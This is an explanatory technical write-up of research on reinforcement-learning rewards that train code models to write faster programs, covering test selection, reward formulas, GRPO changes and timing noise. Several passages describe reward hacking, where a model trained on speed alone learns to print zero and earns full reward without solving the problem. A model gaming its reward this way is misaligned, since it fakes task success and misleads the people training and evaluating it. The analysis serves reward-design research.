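CV stands for coefficient of variation, which measures spread relative to the typical value. The interquartile range is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted list. A problem is duration-filterable if the result is at least 0.3.

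Take two invented problems with five tests each. In a sorted list of five times, the quartiles are the second and fourth values.

| | Typical times on the five tests (s) | Interquartile range | Median | Robust CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem X | 0.06, 0.07, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Problem Y | 0.064, 0.065, 0.065, 0.066, 3.0 | 0.001 | 0.065 | 0.015 |

Problem X qualifies and Problem Y does not, although Y has the longer average time. One slow test is not enough for Y to qualify, because the interquartile range excludes the extremes. A problem also doesn't need tests that run for seconds. All five tests of X finish in less than half a second, but they cover a wide range of workloads.

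The table below compares the three sets of tests. The running times come from the 1,000 training problems, and the last column comes from 2,423 problems before the selection.

| Tests | Mean time | Tests longer than 1 s | Duration-filterable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.088 s | 0.42% | 3.8% at most |
| New correctness tests | 0.137 s | 1.54% | 15.2% |
| Optimisation tests | 0.334 s | 6.87% | 48.2% |

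The highest share for any of the three categories of original tests is 3.8 per cent. Applying the criterion to all 2,723 problems left 1,302, which the study used for training and testing. These problems have 176,249 correct human solutions, about 135 each.

The criterion measures how much running time varies between tests, but the reward depends on how much it varies between programs. If every solution to a problem took 0.1 seconds on small lists and one second on large ones, the problem could qualify even though no solution was faster than another. Chambon and colleagues considered measuring the spread between solutions but decided against it because the result would depend on which programs happened to be available, and a few extremely slow ones could make a problem look informative. For WEDGE, Yang and colleagues did select problems whose solutions differed widely in instruction counts.

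### Training on problems without the spread

Chambon and colleagues tested their selection rule by training models on three sets of 1,000 problems. One set contained only duration-filterable problems, and another contained none. The third contained 478 duration-filterable problems, roughly the same proportion as the full dataset. All the problems had passed the same correctness filters. The scores are pass@1 at p30, in per cent, after 5,000 updates.

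| Reward | Filterable problems | Mixture | Non-filterable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail on all the new tests | 9.3 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Correct and among the fastest 30% of human solutions | 16.1 | 13.3 | 9.1 |

Without the spread in running time, the model trained on speed rank scored 43.5 per cent lower in relative terms, and 50 per cent lower at p10. On non-filterable problems, rewarding speed rank gave a p30 score only 0.8 points higher than pass/fail training. The reward still ranks programs on those problems, but when the tests all take about the same time, timing error accounts for much of the ranking.

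The comparison somewhat favours the filterable problems because the 302 test problems had to meet the same criterion, so a model may do better on them simply because it trained on similar problems. The pass/fail results give a rough idea of the size of this effect, since that reward doesn't depend on ranking programs by speed. Under it, the score fell by 10.8 per cent, about a quarter of the 43.5 per cent fall under the speed reward. Most of the larger fall therefore seems to come from the missing differences in running time.

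## Combining correctness and speed in one reward

Better tests produce more useful running times, but the training system still has to combine those times with the pass/fail result in a single reward. Chambon and colleagues tried dozens of ways to do this when training Qwen 2.5 7B. The best one raised the model's p50 score by half compared with pass/fail training on the same tests. Some of the others barely made the code faster, while others made it incorrect more often.

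### Adding running time to the reward

The most direct approach adds a score for speed to the score for correctness:

reward = correctness + speed score − 1.

The correctness score is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. In the linear version, the speed score is 1 minus a tenth of the average running time in seconds. A correct program therefore earns 0.9 if its tests take one second on average and 0 if they take ten. In the logarithmic version, the speed score falls by a third each time the running time grows tenfold.

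On the original tests, the linear and logarithmic versions of the reward both raised the p30 score only from 7.7 to 8.3 per cent. If a program's average time falls from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds, the linear reward rises by 0.005, while a correct program earns 1 more than a wrong one of the same speed. The logarithmic reward rises by 0.1 for the same saving, but it worked no better. A more sensitive scale magnifies timing errors as well as real differences in speed, and those differences are small on such short tests.

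| Reward | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Linear time, original tests | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Logarithmic time, original tests | 43.2 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Pass/fail, with the new tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Linear time, optimisation tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Logarithmic time, optimisation tests | 42.5 | 21.2 | 11.1 | 3.5 |

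Repeated training runs of this model suggest that two runs with identical settings can differ by about 2 points at p100 and p50, 1.6 at p30 and 0.7 at p10. Given that variation, timing the optimisation tests produced a small gain at the strictest thresholds and no clear gain at p50, compared with pass/fail training on the new tests. It also lowered correctness by about 4 points, which is more than chance would explain.

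The formula has two faults that better tests would not fix. It does not account for how fast a program can be on each problem, so a program that takes 0.1 seconds receives the same reward whether human solutions take 0.05 seconds or 5 seconds. It also rewards wrong programs for speed. One that finishes almost instantly receives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a correct program that averages ten seconds. In their main text, Chambon and colleagues describe the speed score as a bonus for correct programs only, but in their appendix they give the formula above and acknowledge this effect.

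### Before, during or after the run

The remaining rewards depend on whether the program is fast enough rather than on how many seconds it takes. A training system can test this at three points. The examples here all use a collapsed reward, which is +1 if the program is both correct and fast enough and −1 otherwise.

Before the run, the system can choose which optimisation tests to use. One configuration keeps the tests that human solutions finish in less than 2 seconds on average. It gives the program half a second per test and allows it to exceed that limit on up to a tenth of the tests.

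The system can also skip the selection and encourage speed only through the time limit. With a half-second limit on every optimisation test and the same allowance for timeouts, the scores were almost the same. Few optimisation tests take longer than 2 seconds, so removing those tests changes little.

After the run, the system can compare the recorded times with those of human solutions. With this method, each test may run for up to ten seconds, and the program counts as fast enough if its average rank is in the top 30 per cent.

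| Pressure for speed | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pass/fail, with the new tests) | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Before: only tests under 2 s, limit 0.5 s | 46.9 | 29.2 | 17.4 | 5.7 |
| During: all tests, limit 0.5 s | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| After: average rank in the top 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |

The choice of threshold mattered more than the point at which the system applied it. When the filter kept only tests under 0.1 seconds, p50 was 20.2 per cent, no better than with pass/fail training, because almost any correct program can finish such tests in time. A limit of 2 seconds per test gave a p50 of 22.1 per cent, and accepting the top 80 per cent of ranks gave 22.9 per cent.

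The p50, p30 and p10 scores are based on ranks, which could favour a model trained on ranks. Chambon and colleagues therefore scored their models under 60 criteria, including time limits and selections of tests. The good results did not depend on the choice of score. The model trained on the top 50 per cent of ranks came within one point of the best score on 58 of the criteria. The model trained with the half-second limit did so on 54, and the top-30 and 2-second-filter models each did so on 52.

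Unlike ranking, a fixed time limit doesn't require a collection of human solutions with stored running times. But ranking adapts to each problem, and the system can change the threshold without rerunning any programs.

### Two kinds of percentile

There are two ways to turn times on many tests into one rank. Suppose four people have solved a problem with three tests. The table gives each solution's position on each test, where 0 is the fastest and 100 the slowest.

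| Solution | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Anna's | 0 | 75 | 50 | 42 |
| Ben's | 50 | 0 | 75 | 42 |
| Carla's | 75 | 50 | 0 | 42 |
| David's | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The per-test percentile is the average in the last column, so the new program scores 25. The leaderboard percentile ranks the solutions by that average. The new program has the lowest average, so it ranks first, with a leaderboard percentile of 0.

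When different solutions are fast on different tests, their average per-test percentiles bunch together, and the leaderboard percentile spreads them out. But a program that ranks first cannot improve its leaderboard percentile, though it can still lower its per-test percentile. Over 127,841 human solutions to the training problems, the two measures gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97) but differed by 12.7 points on average. The top-30 reward uses the per-test percentile, and the p50, p30 and p10 scores use the leaderboard percentile.

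Chambon and colleagues compared 17 formulas for summarising the times and chose the average position. The total running time varied too much between repeated measurements, and a few long tests can dominate it. The number of tests on which a program beats the average human solution was also unstable on some problems. The average position typically changed by 3 points when they repeated the measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart. Leaving out the slower half of the tests raised the typical change to 5.3 points.

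### Why a separate limit for each test failed

Another way to adapt to the problem is to give each test its own time limit, taken from the human times on that test. This relative limit worked badly, even though it seems similar to ranking.

In the example above, suppose the limit on each test is the fastest human time. The new program is the best overall, yet it misses all three limits. Anna's, Ben's and Carla's solutions each match one limit and miss the other two. The limits combine the strengths of several solutions, and there may be no single program that has all of those strengths.

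Chambon and colleagues set the limits at the 30th, 50th and 80th percentiles of human times. They stopped training after 5,000 updates because too many groups had zero advantage. The p100 scores were 31.0, 35.5 and 35.1 per cent. At the same stage, the model trained with the 2-second filter scored 42.9 per cent, and one trained on the top 30 per cent of the leaderboard scored 40.9 per cent.

Even the 80th-percentile limit is stricter than it looks. A program may miss the limit on only a tenth of the tests. If the tests are so short that a program's speed ranking on each is mostly chance, an ordinary correct program would miss the limit on about 20 per cent of them, twice the share the rule allows.

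Another way to set the limits avoids most of this problem. It ranks the human solutions by their average position, keeps the best 80 per cent and sets each test's limit to the time the slowest of them took. This gave 45.0 per cent at p100 and 29.3 per cent at p50. Keeping only the best 20 per cent of solutions lowered the p100 result to 39.2 per cent.

### Four programs under five rewards

Once the system knows whether a program is correct and whether it is fast enough, it has to combine the two answers. Write c = +1 for a correct program and −1 for a wrong one, and g = +1 for a program that is fast enough and −1 for one that is too slow. Chambon and colleagues compared these rewards:

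- Speed only: g
- Additive blend: (c + g) / 2
- Multitask: c on half of the training tasks and g on the other half
- Two-gate: (1 + c)(1 + g) / 4 − (1 − c) / 2
- Collapsed: (1 + c)(1 + g) / 2 − 1

In the pair-counting example, program A is correct and fast, program C is correct and slow, and program D always prints zero. A fourth program, E, compares every number with every other but also counts each number as equal to itself, so it is wrong and slow.

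| Program | c | g | Speed only | Additive | Multitask | Two-gate | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: wrong, fast | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 or +1 | −1 | −1 |
| E: wrong, slow | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C: correct, slow | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 or −1 | 0 | −1 |
| A: correct, fast | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Under the speed-only reward, printing zero earns as much as solving the problem and is much easier to learn. The additive blend gives A the highest reward but gives C and D equal rewards, so a model that cannot find a solution like A earns as much for a fast wrong program as for a slow correct one. In the multitask version, D fails on the correctness tasks and fully succeeds on the speed tasks, so training pushes the model in opposite directions.

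The two-gate and collapsed rewards both have a correctness gate, and both count a wrong output on an optimisation test as a failure, although a timeout there only counts against speed. The two-gate reward scores C, a correct but slow program, halfway between failure and success, while the collapsed reward gives it the same score as a wrong program. If a group contains only wrong programs and slow correct ones, the model can therefore learn from the two-gate reward but not from the collapsed one.

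### What each reward produced

The scores below come from Qwen 2.5 7B, with the top 30 per cent of per-test ranks counted as fast enough. The last column is p50 divided by p100, the share of correct programs that were also in the fastest half.

| Reward | p100 | p50 | p30 | Fast share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, with the new tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 44% |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
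| Multitask | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 72% |
| Additive blend | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 71% |
| Two-gate | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 63% |
| Collapsed | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 68% |

Speed-only training destroyed the model's ability to solve problems. Models trained with the multitask and additive rewards learned to write fast code, and their correct programs were fast slightly more often than those from the collapsed reward. But these models wrote far fewer correct programs, as one would expect when D can earn credit. Afterburner's weighted sum avoided this problem by giving failed programs no credit for speed.

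The collapsed reward beat the two-gate reward by 1.5 points at p50 and lost to it by 1.4 points at p100. Differences this small could be chance, so the results are stronger evidence that the correctness gate helps than that either gated reward is better. *Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation* reports a smaller gain from a collapsed percentile reward on the same model, from 18.1 to 27.7 per cent. In a different setting, *RLPF* (2026) also found a combined reward more reliable than correctness or running time alone.

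The collapsed reward also improved the best of ten attempts (pass@10) compared with pass/fail training on the new tests. Pass@10 rose from 47.2 to 56.1 per cent at p50, and from 9.6 to 18.6 per cent at p10. The model had become more likely to find fast solutions at all. If it had only learned to give its best existing answer first, pass@1 would have risen while pass@10 stayed about the same.

### Why yes or no worked better than a finer scale

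A yes/no reward discards information by scoring a correct program at the 31st percentile as a failure and one at the 29th as a full success. Chambon and colleagues also tried graded versions of the two-gate reward. In some, a correct program earns 1 − q, where q is its percentile as a fraction. Others raised the minimum reward for correct programs to a third or a half, to protect correctness.

The table illustrates the effect with a group that contains A, B, C and D, where the three correct programs are at the 8th, 40th and 85th percentiles. It lists each program's advantage and the p50 score that Qwen 2.5 7B reached with the reward.

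| Reward for correct programs | A | B | C | D | p50 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, top 30% | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 31.3 |
| From 0 to 1 | +0.75 | +0.43 | −0.02 | −1.17 | 24.3 |
| From 0.5 to 1 | +0.63 | +0.47 | +0.24 | −1.33 | 21.4 |

With the finer rewards, the wrong program lowers the average enough to give the middling program B a clearly positive advantage. When every correct program earns at least 0.5, even C gets one. The training then resembles pass/fail training, which reached 20.6 per cent. Raising the minimum from 0 to 0.5 did not improve correctness either, as p100 was 47.6 per cent with the lower minimum and 46.4 per cent with the higher one.

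Chambon and colleagues attribute part of the difference to timing noise. Rounding the percentile to ten levels raised p50 from 24.3 to 27.5 per cent, they believe because rounding filters out small errors. This evidence is not very strong. In their main comparison, p50 is 27.5 per cent with leaderboard ranks and 25.4 with per-test ranks, and 25.4 is too close to 24.3 to rule out chance. Rounding also enlarges errors near the boundary between two levels, where a tiny change in time moves a program across.

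The threshold is probably the more important part. A stricter one concentrates the positive advantages on the fastest programs but makes success rarer. Tightening it from the top 80 to the top 50 per cent of ranks raised p50 from 22.9 to 30.5 per cent, and tightening it further to the top 30 added less than one percentage point. The published results include no stricter per-test threshold, so they do not show at what point further tightening would start to lower p50.

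### Additive rewards on a stronger model

On CWM 32B, the additive blend came much closer to the gated rewards.

| Reward, CWM 32B | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, with the new tests | 71.5 | 35.6 | 17.1 | 4.7 |
| Additive blend | 68.3 | 49.9 | 31.0 | 10.0 |
| Two-gate | 70.4 | 48.2 | 29.1 | 9.1 |
| Collapsed | 70.2 | 50.4 | 30.9 | 9.8 |

Training with the additive and collapsed rewards produces code of indistinguishable speed here. The model trained with the additive reward scores 1.9 points lower on correctness, slightly more than the roughly 1.6 points by which two identical runs of this model might differ. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the correctness gap was 10.4 points.

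The reason may be that CWM already solves most of the problems. When nearly all the rollouts in a group are correct, few wrong programs can earn reward for speed, and the additive reward mostly compares correct programs by speed. If so, the danger of an additive reward would return on harder problems, where the model fails more often. Chambon and colleagues did not test this.

### How much the tests and the reward contributed

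The best models were trained with both new tests and a new reward, so their total improvement over ordinary training combines the effects of both. These effects can be separated using the pass/fail runs on the new tests.

| Model | p50, original tests | p50, new tests | p50, new tests and top-30 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.0 | 20.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.1 | 28.7 | 39.6 |
| CWM 32B | 30.7 | 35.6 | 50.4 |

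For Qwen 2.5 7B, the tests added 2.6 points and the reward added another 10.7. For CWM 32B, the gains were 4.9 and 14.8 points. The reward therefore accounts for about 80 per cent of the total gain on Qwen 2.5 7B, about 75 per cent on CWM 32B, and a little under 60 per cent on Qwen 2.5 32B.

The reward's larger share of the improvement is its contribution once good tests are in place, and does not show that the reward would have worked nearly as well without them. The study did not try the ranking reward on the original tests, and rewarding raw running time on those tests produced almost no improvement.

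The new correctness tests accounted for most of CWM's gain from the tests, bringing p50 to 35.5 per cent on their own. Adding the optimisation tests as further pass/fail checks raised p50 only to 35.6 per cent. Long tests do little to encourage faster code if any correct program that finishes within ten seconds earns the full reward.

The comparison also qualifies the claim that correctness did not suffer. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the top-30 reward scored 55.7 per cent at p100, slightly higher than ordinary training at 54.8. But pass/fail training with the new tests scored 60.0, so most of the gain from the better tests was lost when the speed reward was used. A leaderboard-based two-gate reward with ten levels scored 59.3 at p100 and still reached 37.6 at p50. For this model, giving full credit only for speed may have penalized slow correct programs too heavily.

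The absolute percentages also depend heavily on the timing correction described earlier. When Chambon and colleagues reduced the constant added to the stored human times from about 50 to 34 milliseconds, the p10 score fell from 38.8 to 1.2 per cent for CWM after ordinary training and from 57.8 to 4.2 per cent for the top-30 model, even though the programs and their measured times were the same. The models' ranking stayed the same, so the comparisons between rewards are much more reliable than any single p10 score.

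### Screening rewards without training a model

Training a 7B model takes 64 GPUs about a day, and training a 32B model takes 256 GPUs a day and a half. Testing every filter, time limit and threshold in full training runs would have taken too much compute, so Chambon and colleagues built an offline simulator to rule out poor choices before training.

The simulator uses human solutions in place of the model's programs and stored running times in place of the sandbox. It starts with slow solutions, applies the filter, limit or ranking under test, and records how many pass. It then gradually moves to faster solutions, as if a model were improving during training. This produces a curve of pass rate against solution quality. Three invented curves illustrate what the researchers looked for.

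| Setting | Slowest | Slow | Middling | Fast | Fastest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 8% |
| Too loose | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Useful | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 50% |

With the strict setting, every attempt by a model that still writes slow code would fail, so all its groups would have zero advantage. With the loose setting, the model could earn the reward without making its code any faster. The useful setting rewards each improvement, and its curve is a straight diagonal from 0 to 100 per cent.

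The researchers then compared these curves with the p30 scores of Qwen 2.5 7B after training. Distance from the diagonal was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.83, so settings whose curves were closer to the diagonal tended to produce faster code. How consistently the curve rose predicted the scores almost as well (0.79), followed by how steep it was (0.72). Small irregularities in the curve did not predict the scores.

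The published significance levels imply that these correlations rest on about 18 training runs. Most of the settings had already passed the screening, so the correlations are weak evidence about whether the simulator also rejected settings that would have worked. The simulator also cannot detect every bad reward, because its programs came from people trying to solve the problems, while a model in training may discover that it can earn reward by printing zero. It measures how the reward changes as programs improve, but doesn't show how a model will respond to being trained on that reward.

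### The trade-off on hard problems

Chambon and colleagues say that with the additive and multitask rewards, a model's code becomes faster only by becoming less correct, and that the two-gate and collapsed rewards overcome this tradeoff. Four of the same authors worked on a more direct study of the tradeoff, which suggests that a correctness gate is not always enough.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) varied only the size of the tests. They trained CWM 32B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CodeContests+ with a pass/fail reward. In the loosest version, a program had to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters. Each further version raised the limit tenfold, and the strictest used every test. A brute-force program like C can pass the small tests but runs out of time or memory on the large ones.

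On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, strict training reduced the number of programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, but wrong answers and crashes increased by about as much, so the share of solved problems hardly changed. The increase is unexpected, because any program that passes the full set also passes the small tests. The pattern was the same when the model could run Python or use a terminal as it worked. The smaller Qwen model showed this trade-off even on medium problems, so it occurs when problems approach the limit of what a model can do.

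A slow program might also be wrong, which would distort this count. Zheng and colleagues gave the programs that had run out of time or memory 100 times as long to run, and 16 to 40 per cent of them then passed every test. For those that still did not finish, a language model judged the code, and people checked the disputed cases. In all, 5 to 32 per cent of the programs counted as time or memory failures were wrong, but the trade-off remained after correcting for this.

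The two trained models also offered a way to adjust speed without further training. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training changes. Zheng and colleagues combined the weights of the loosely and strictly trained models:

new weights = (1 − α) × loose weights + α × strict weights.

This gives the loose model at α = 0 and the strict model at α = 1, with a gradual transition in between. At α = 2, which is the same step again beyond the strict model, correct programs became faster still. On 141 medium and hard problems that both the α = 2 model and the strict model solved, the average speedup over the strict model was 1.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). On those where the strict model's solution took more than a second, the average speedup was 1.30.

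This method trades speed against correctness without improving the best available tradeoff. From α = −0.5 to 1.5, CWM solved a nearly constant share of hard problems in the tool-use setting, but wrong answers replaced time and memory failures. Outside this range, the model increasingly reached its output length limit before producing a usable answer.

The rewards in this experiment already had a correctness gate, so a wrong program could not earn credit by being fast. The gate removes the incentive to write program D, but it does not make an efficient algorithm easier to write correctly. Chambon and colleagues found a similar loss of correctness with their top-30 reward. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, CWM's pass@1 was 25.8 per cent with that reward, compared with 29.8 per cent after ordinary training.

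## Learning from sparse and noisy rewards

A reward can leave the model unchanged even when its tests are sound and its times are accurate. With GRPO, the model learns only from differences in reward between rollouts for the same problem, and a strict speed requirement often removes those differences. Some of the remaining differences are timing errors, and the usual GRPO formula can give such an error as much weight as a real success. Chambon and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm before comparing their rewards.

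### Groups in which every program fails

When Chambon and colleagues began training Qwen 2.5 7B with yes/no speed rewards, around 40 to 50 per cent of groups could have zero advantage, usually because every program in the group had failed, but sometimes because every program had succeeded.

If each program succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G rollouts has zero advantage with probability

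(1 − p)^G + p^G.

| Chance that one program succeeds | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | 72% | 52% |

These groups take as much compute as any other, because the model writes the programs and the sandbox runs each one on many tests before the system throws the results away. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) points out that such groups also shrink the average update if they stay in a batch.

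Chambon and colleagues increased the number of rollouts per problem, which produces fewer zero-advantage groups and makes the group average more reliable. But each update can process only a limited amount of text, so with more rollouts per problem, each update covers fewer problems.

Giving every problem the same number of rollouts is also wasteful. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with eight rollouts per problem, where a hard problem may get no correct answer while an easy one gets more than it needs. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the GRPO update is largest when about half the answers succeed, which suggests moving rollouts towards problems of that difficulty. The Meta study used the same number of rollouts for every problem.

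During ordinary pass/fail training of Qwen 2.5 7B, the system skipped 25 per cent of batches over the whole run because they lacked any advantage. Adding the optimisation tests raised this to 28 per cent, and requiring solutions to rank in the fastest 30 per cent raised it to 32 per cent. The rate rose by 9 per cent in relative terms on Qwen 2.5 32B and fell by 10 per cent on CWM 32B.

CWM's rate fell because it already solves many of the problems almost every time. If 98 per cent of its programs for a problem are correct, 72 per cent of groups contain only successes under pass/fail training. If only 60 per cent of the correct programs are fast enough, the success rate drops to 59 per cent and nearly every group contains both successes and failures. A speed requirement therefore gives the model more to learn from on easy problems but less on hard ones.

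The sparser reward may also delay learning. After 1,000 updates, Qwen 2.5 32B trained with the top-30 reward solved 46.1 per cent of the test problems, about three points less than with ordinary training. By 10,000 updates it had caught up, and its p50 score had risen from 23.4 to 39.6 per cent.

### Larger batches

In the Meta study, a typical answer, including the model's reasoning, is about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and one update uses about 480,000 tokens. That is enough for only about three problems with 16 rollouts each, so a single group with misleading times can strongly affect an update.

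Averaging over more groups reduces this effect. If the errors are independent, using four times as many groups halves the typical error in the update. Chambon and colleagues report that larger batches gave relative increases of 10 to 25 per cent in p100, up to 35 per cent in p50 and up to 60 per cent in p30, depending on the reward.

Smoother updates plausibly explain the gains from larger batches, since the gains are largest on the strictest scores, where successes are rarest and timing errors matter most. But if the number of updates stays the same, a larger batch also provides more rollouts to train on, and the published ranges don't separate the two effects.

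### A small timing error with a large advantage

As the comparison with RLOO showed, GRPO can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 16 correct programs are equally fast and should all receive the same reward, but one runs when the machine is less busy and receives 0.02 more. The group average rises by 0.00125, so that program's reward is 0.01875 above average. The standard deviation is 0.00484, so the normalised advantage is 0.01875 / 0.00484, or about 3.9, the same as for a single real success among 15 failures.

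| Group of 16 rollouts | Advantage of the best rollouts, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| One gets 0.02 more by chance, the others tie | +3.87 | +0.02 |
| One success (+1), 15 failures (−1) | +3.87 | +1.88 |
| Eight successes, eight failures | +1.00 | +1.00 |

When one of G rollouts scores higher than the rest and the rest tie, its normalised advantage is √(G − 1), however small the difference in reward. That is 1.73 with four rollouts, 3.87 with 16 and 7.94 with 64. Using more rollouts to avoid zero-advantage groups therefore amplifies small differences further, unless the advantage is computed without dividing by the standard deviation.

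Chambon and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, following *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), in which Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a version without the division. They argue that the division gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, because nearly all the rewards for such a question are the same and their standard deviation is small. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that without the division, the advantage is the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.

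Removing the division by the standard deviation helps most with graded rewards, which can differ by as little as 0.02. Under the collapsed reward, a timing error matters only if it moves a program across the speed threshold, which changes the reward from −1 to +1. If the other 15 programs fail, the mistimed program gets an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 1.88 without it. Removing the division roughly halves the error's weight, but GRPO still cannot distinguish the error from a real success.

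There is also an argument for keeping the division, which gives extra weight to rare successes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that, for large groups with yes/no rewards, ordinary GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, apart from a limit on the size of each update. By that measure, raising a problem's success rate from 1 to 2 per cent is worth about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. The extra weight could help with a sparse reward if the rare successes were real, but with noisy times it also magnifies isolated errors.

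Chambon and colleagues don't report a run that kept the division, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger in their set-up. Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on mathematics problems, whose rewards contain no timing error, and found that it maintained accuracy and kept wrong answers from growing steadily longer.

### Long wrong answers

GRPO usually divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, every token in a 2,000-token answer receives a penalty of 1/2,000, while every token in a 16,000-token answer receives 1/16,000, an eighth as much. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by reasoning longer before it fails. Among successful answers, the division favors short ones, which receive more reinforcement per token.

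Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on incorrect answers contributes significantly to longer outputs. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in GRPO as not very significant, because the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance within an update. That balance is less certain when a strict speed requirement leaves one success among many failures.

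Chambon and colleagues divide by a fixed 32,768 tokens instead, so every token with the same advantage has the same weight. They worried that a model with few successes would get lost in endless incorrect reasoning. By the end of training, answers averaged about 9,000 tokens on easy problems and 16,000 on hard ones, and lengths were similar for pass/fail and speed training.

With a fixed divisor, long answers have more influence on the total update, so the researchers also changed the group average. They weight each reward by the length of its answer:

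average = Σ(length × reward) / Σ length.

Suppose a group has one correct answer of 5,000 tokens and one wrong answer of 15,000, with rewards of +1 and −1. The ordinary average reward is 0, so the advantages are also +1 and −1. Summed over all the tokens, they come to 5,000 − 15,000 = −10,000, which tends to make the group's answers less likely overall. The average weighted by length is −0.5, which gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.5 and the wrong one −0.5. Their totals, +7,500 and −7,500, then cancel.

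### Rewards that go out of date

In the Meta study, half of the machines generate rollouts while the other half update the model. Finished groups of rollouts wait in a queue, so the model may have changed several times before it trains on them.

GRPO partly corrects for changes in the model. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it, and it limits the effect of large ratios. It has no similar correction for changes in the timing service.

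Suppose a program takes 1 second and must finish within 1.05 seconds to rank among the fastest 30 per cent. If the service becomes 10 per cent slower, the program takes 1.1 seconds and its reward falls from +1 to −1. If the slowdown affects a whole group, all the programs may miss the limit, leaving the group with zero advantage. If the service slows down partway through timing a group, a slower program may receive more reward than a faster one.

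Chambon and colleagues adjusted the balance between the two sets of machines so that groups did not wait long, although this left some GPU capacity unused. They also discarded groups more than 30 updates old, which improved scores by about 5 per cent. The 7B model makes 10,000 updates in about a day, so 30 updates take roughly four minutes. The limit removes both rollouts from an older model and running times measured in an earlier state of the sandbox, and it is unclear from the 5 per cent gain which of the two did more harm.

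The researchers also decided against a replay buffer, which stores old rollouts for reuse. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) proposes one for yes/no rewards that favours rollouts with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Running times, unlike the correctness of a mathematical answer, can go out of date. When times are noisy, favouring large advantages would also tend to select rollouts with isolated timing errors, because dividing by the standard deviation gives them some of the largest advantages.

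### Which changes the study measured

Chambon and colleagues report a separate gain for only two of the changes. They adopted the others because of the arguments above or earlier research.

| Change to GRPO | Problem it addresses | Reported gain, relative |
|---|---|---|
| More rollouts per problem | Zero-advantage groups, unreliable averages | None given |
| Larger batches | Noisy updates | 10–25% at p100, up to 35% at p50, up to 60% at p30 |
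| No division by the standard deviation | Too much weight on isolated differences | None given |
| Fixed length divisor and weighted average | Too small a penalty for long wrong answers | None given |
| Discarding groups after 30 updates | Outdated times and rollouts | About 5% |
| Shorter queues and no replay buffer | Outdated times and rollouts | None given |

The 5 per cent gain could be chance. On a p50 score of about 31 per cent, it would be 1.6 points, and two identical runs of Qwen 2.5 7B can differ by 2 points.

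The main results don't measure the value of these changes either, because the pass/fail models used the same modified GRPO as the speed-trained ones. The gains over pass/fail training therefore come from the tests and the reward. Measuring the value of the changes would require training a model with ordinary GRPO on the same tests and reward.

### Variation between identical runs

Chambon and colleagues repeated some of their training runs with the same random seeds and the same problems in the same order, but the results still differed. The machines run at different speeds in each launch, so the model samples different rollouts, the service measures different times and the system drops different batches.

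The researchers combined the deviations from all the repeated set-ups into one estimate for each model. The table gives the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval for a single run, in percentage points of pass@1. The last row shows the uncertainty from having only 302 test problems.

| Source of variation | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Qwen 2.5 7B, 5,000 updates | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
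| Training, Qwen 2.5 7B, 10,000 updates | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Training, CWM 32B, 5,000 updates | 1.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Training, CWM 32B, 10,000 updates | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
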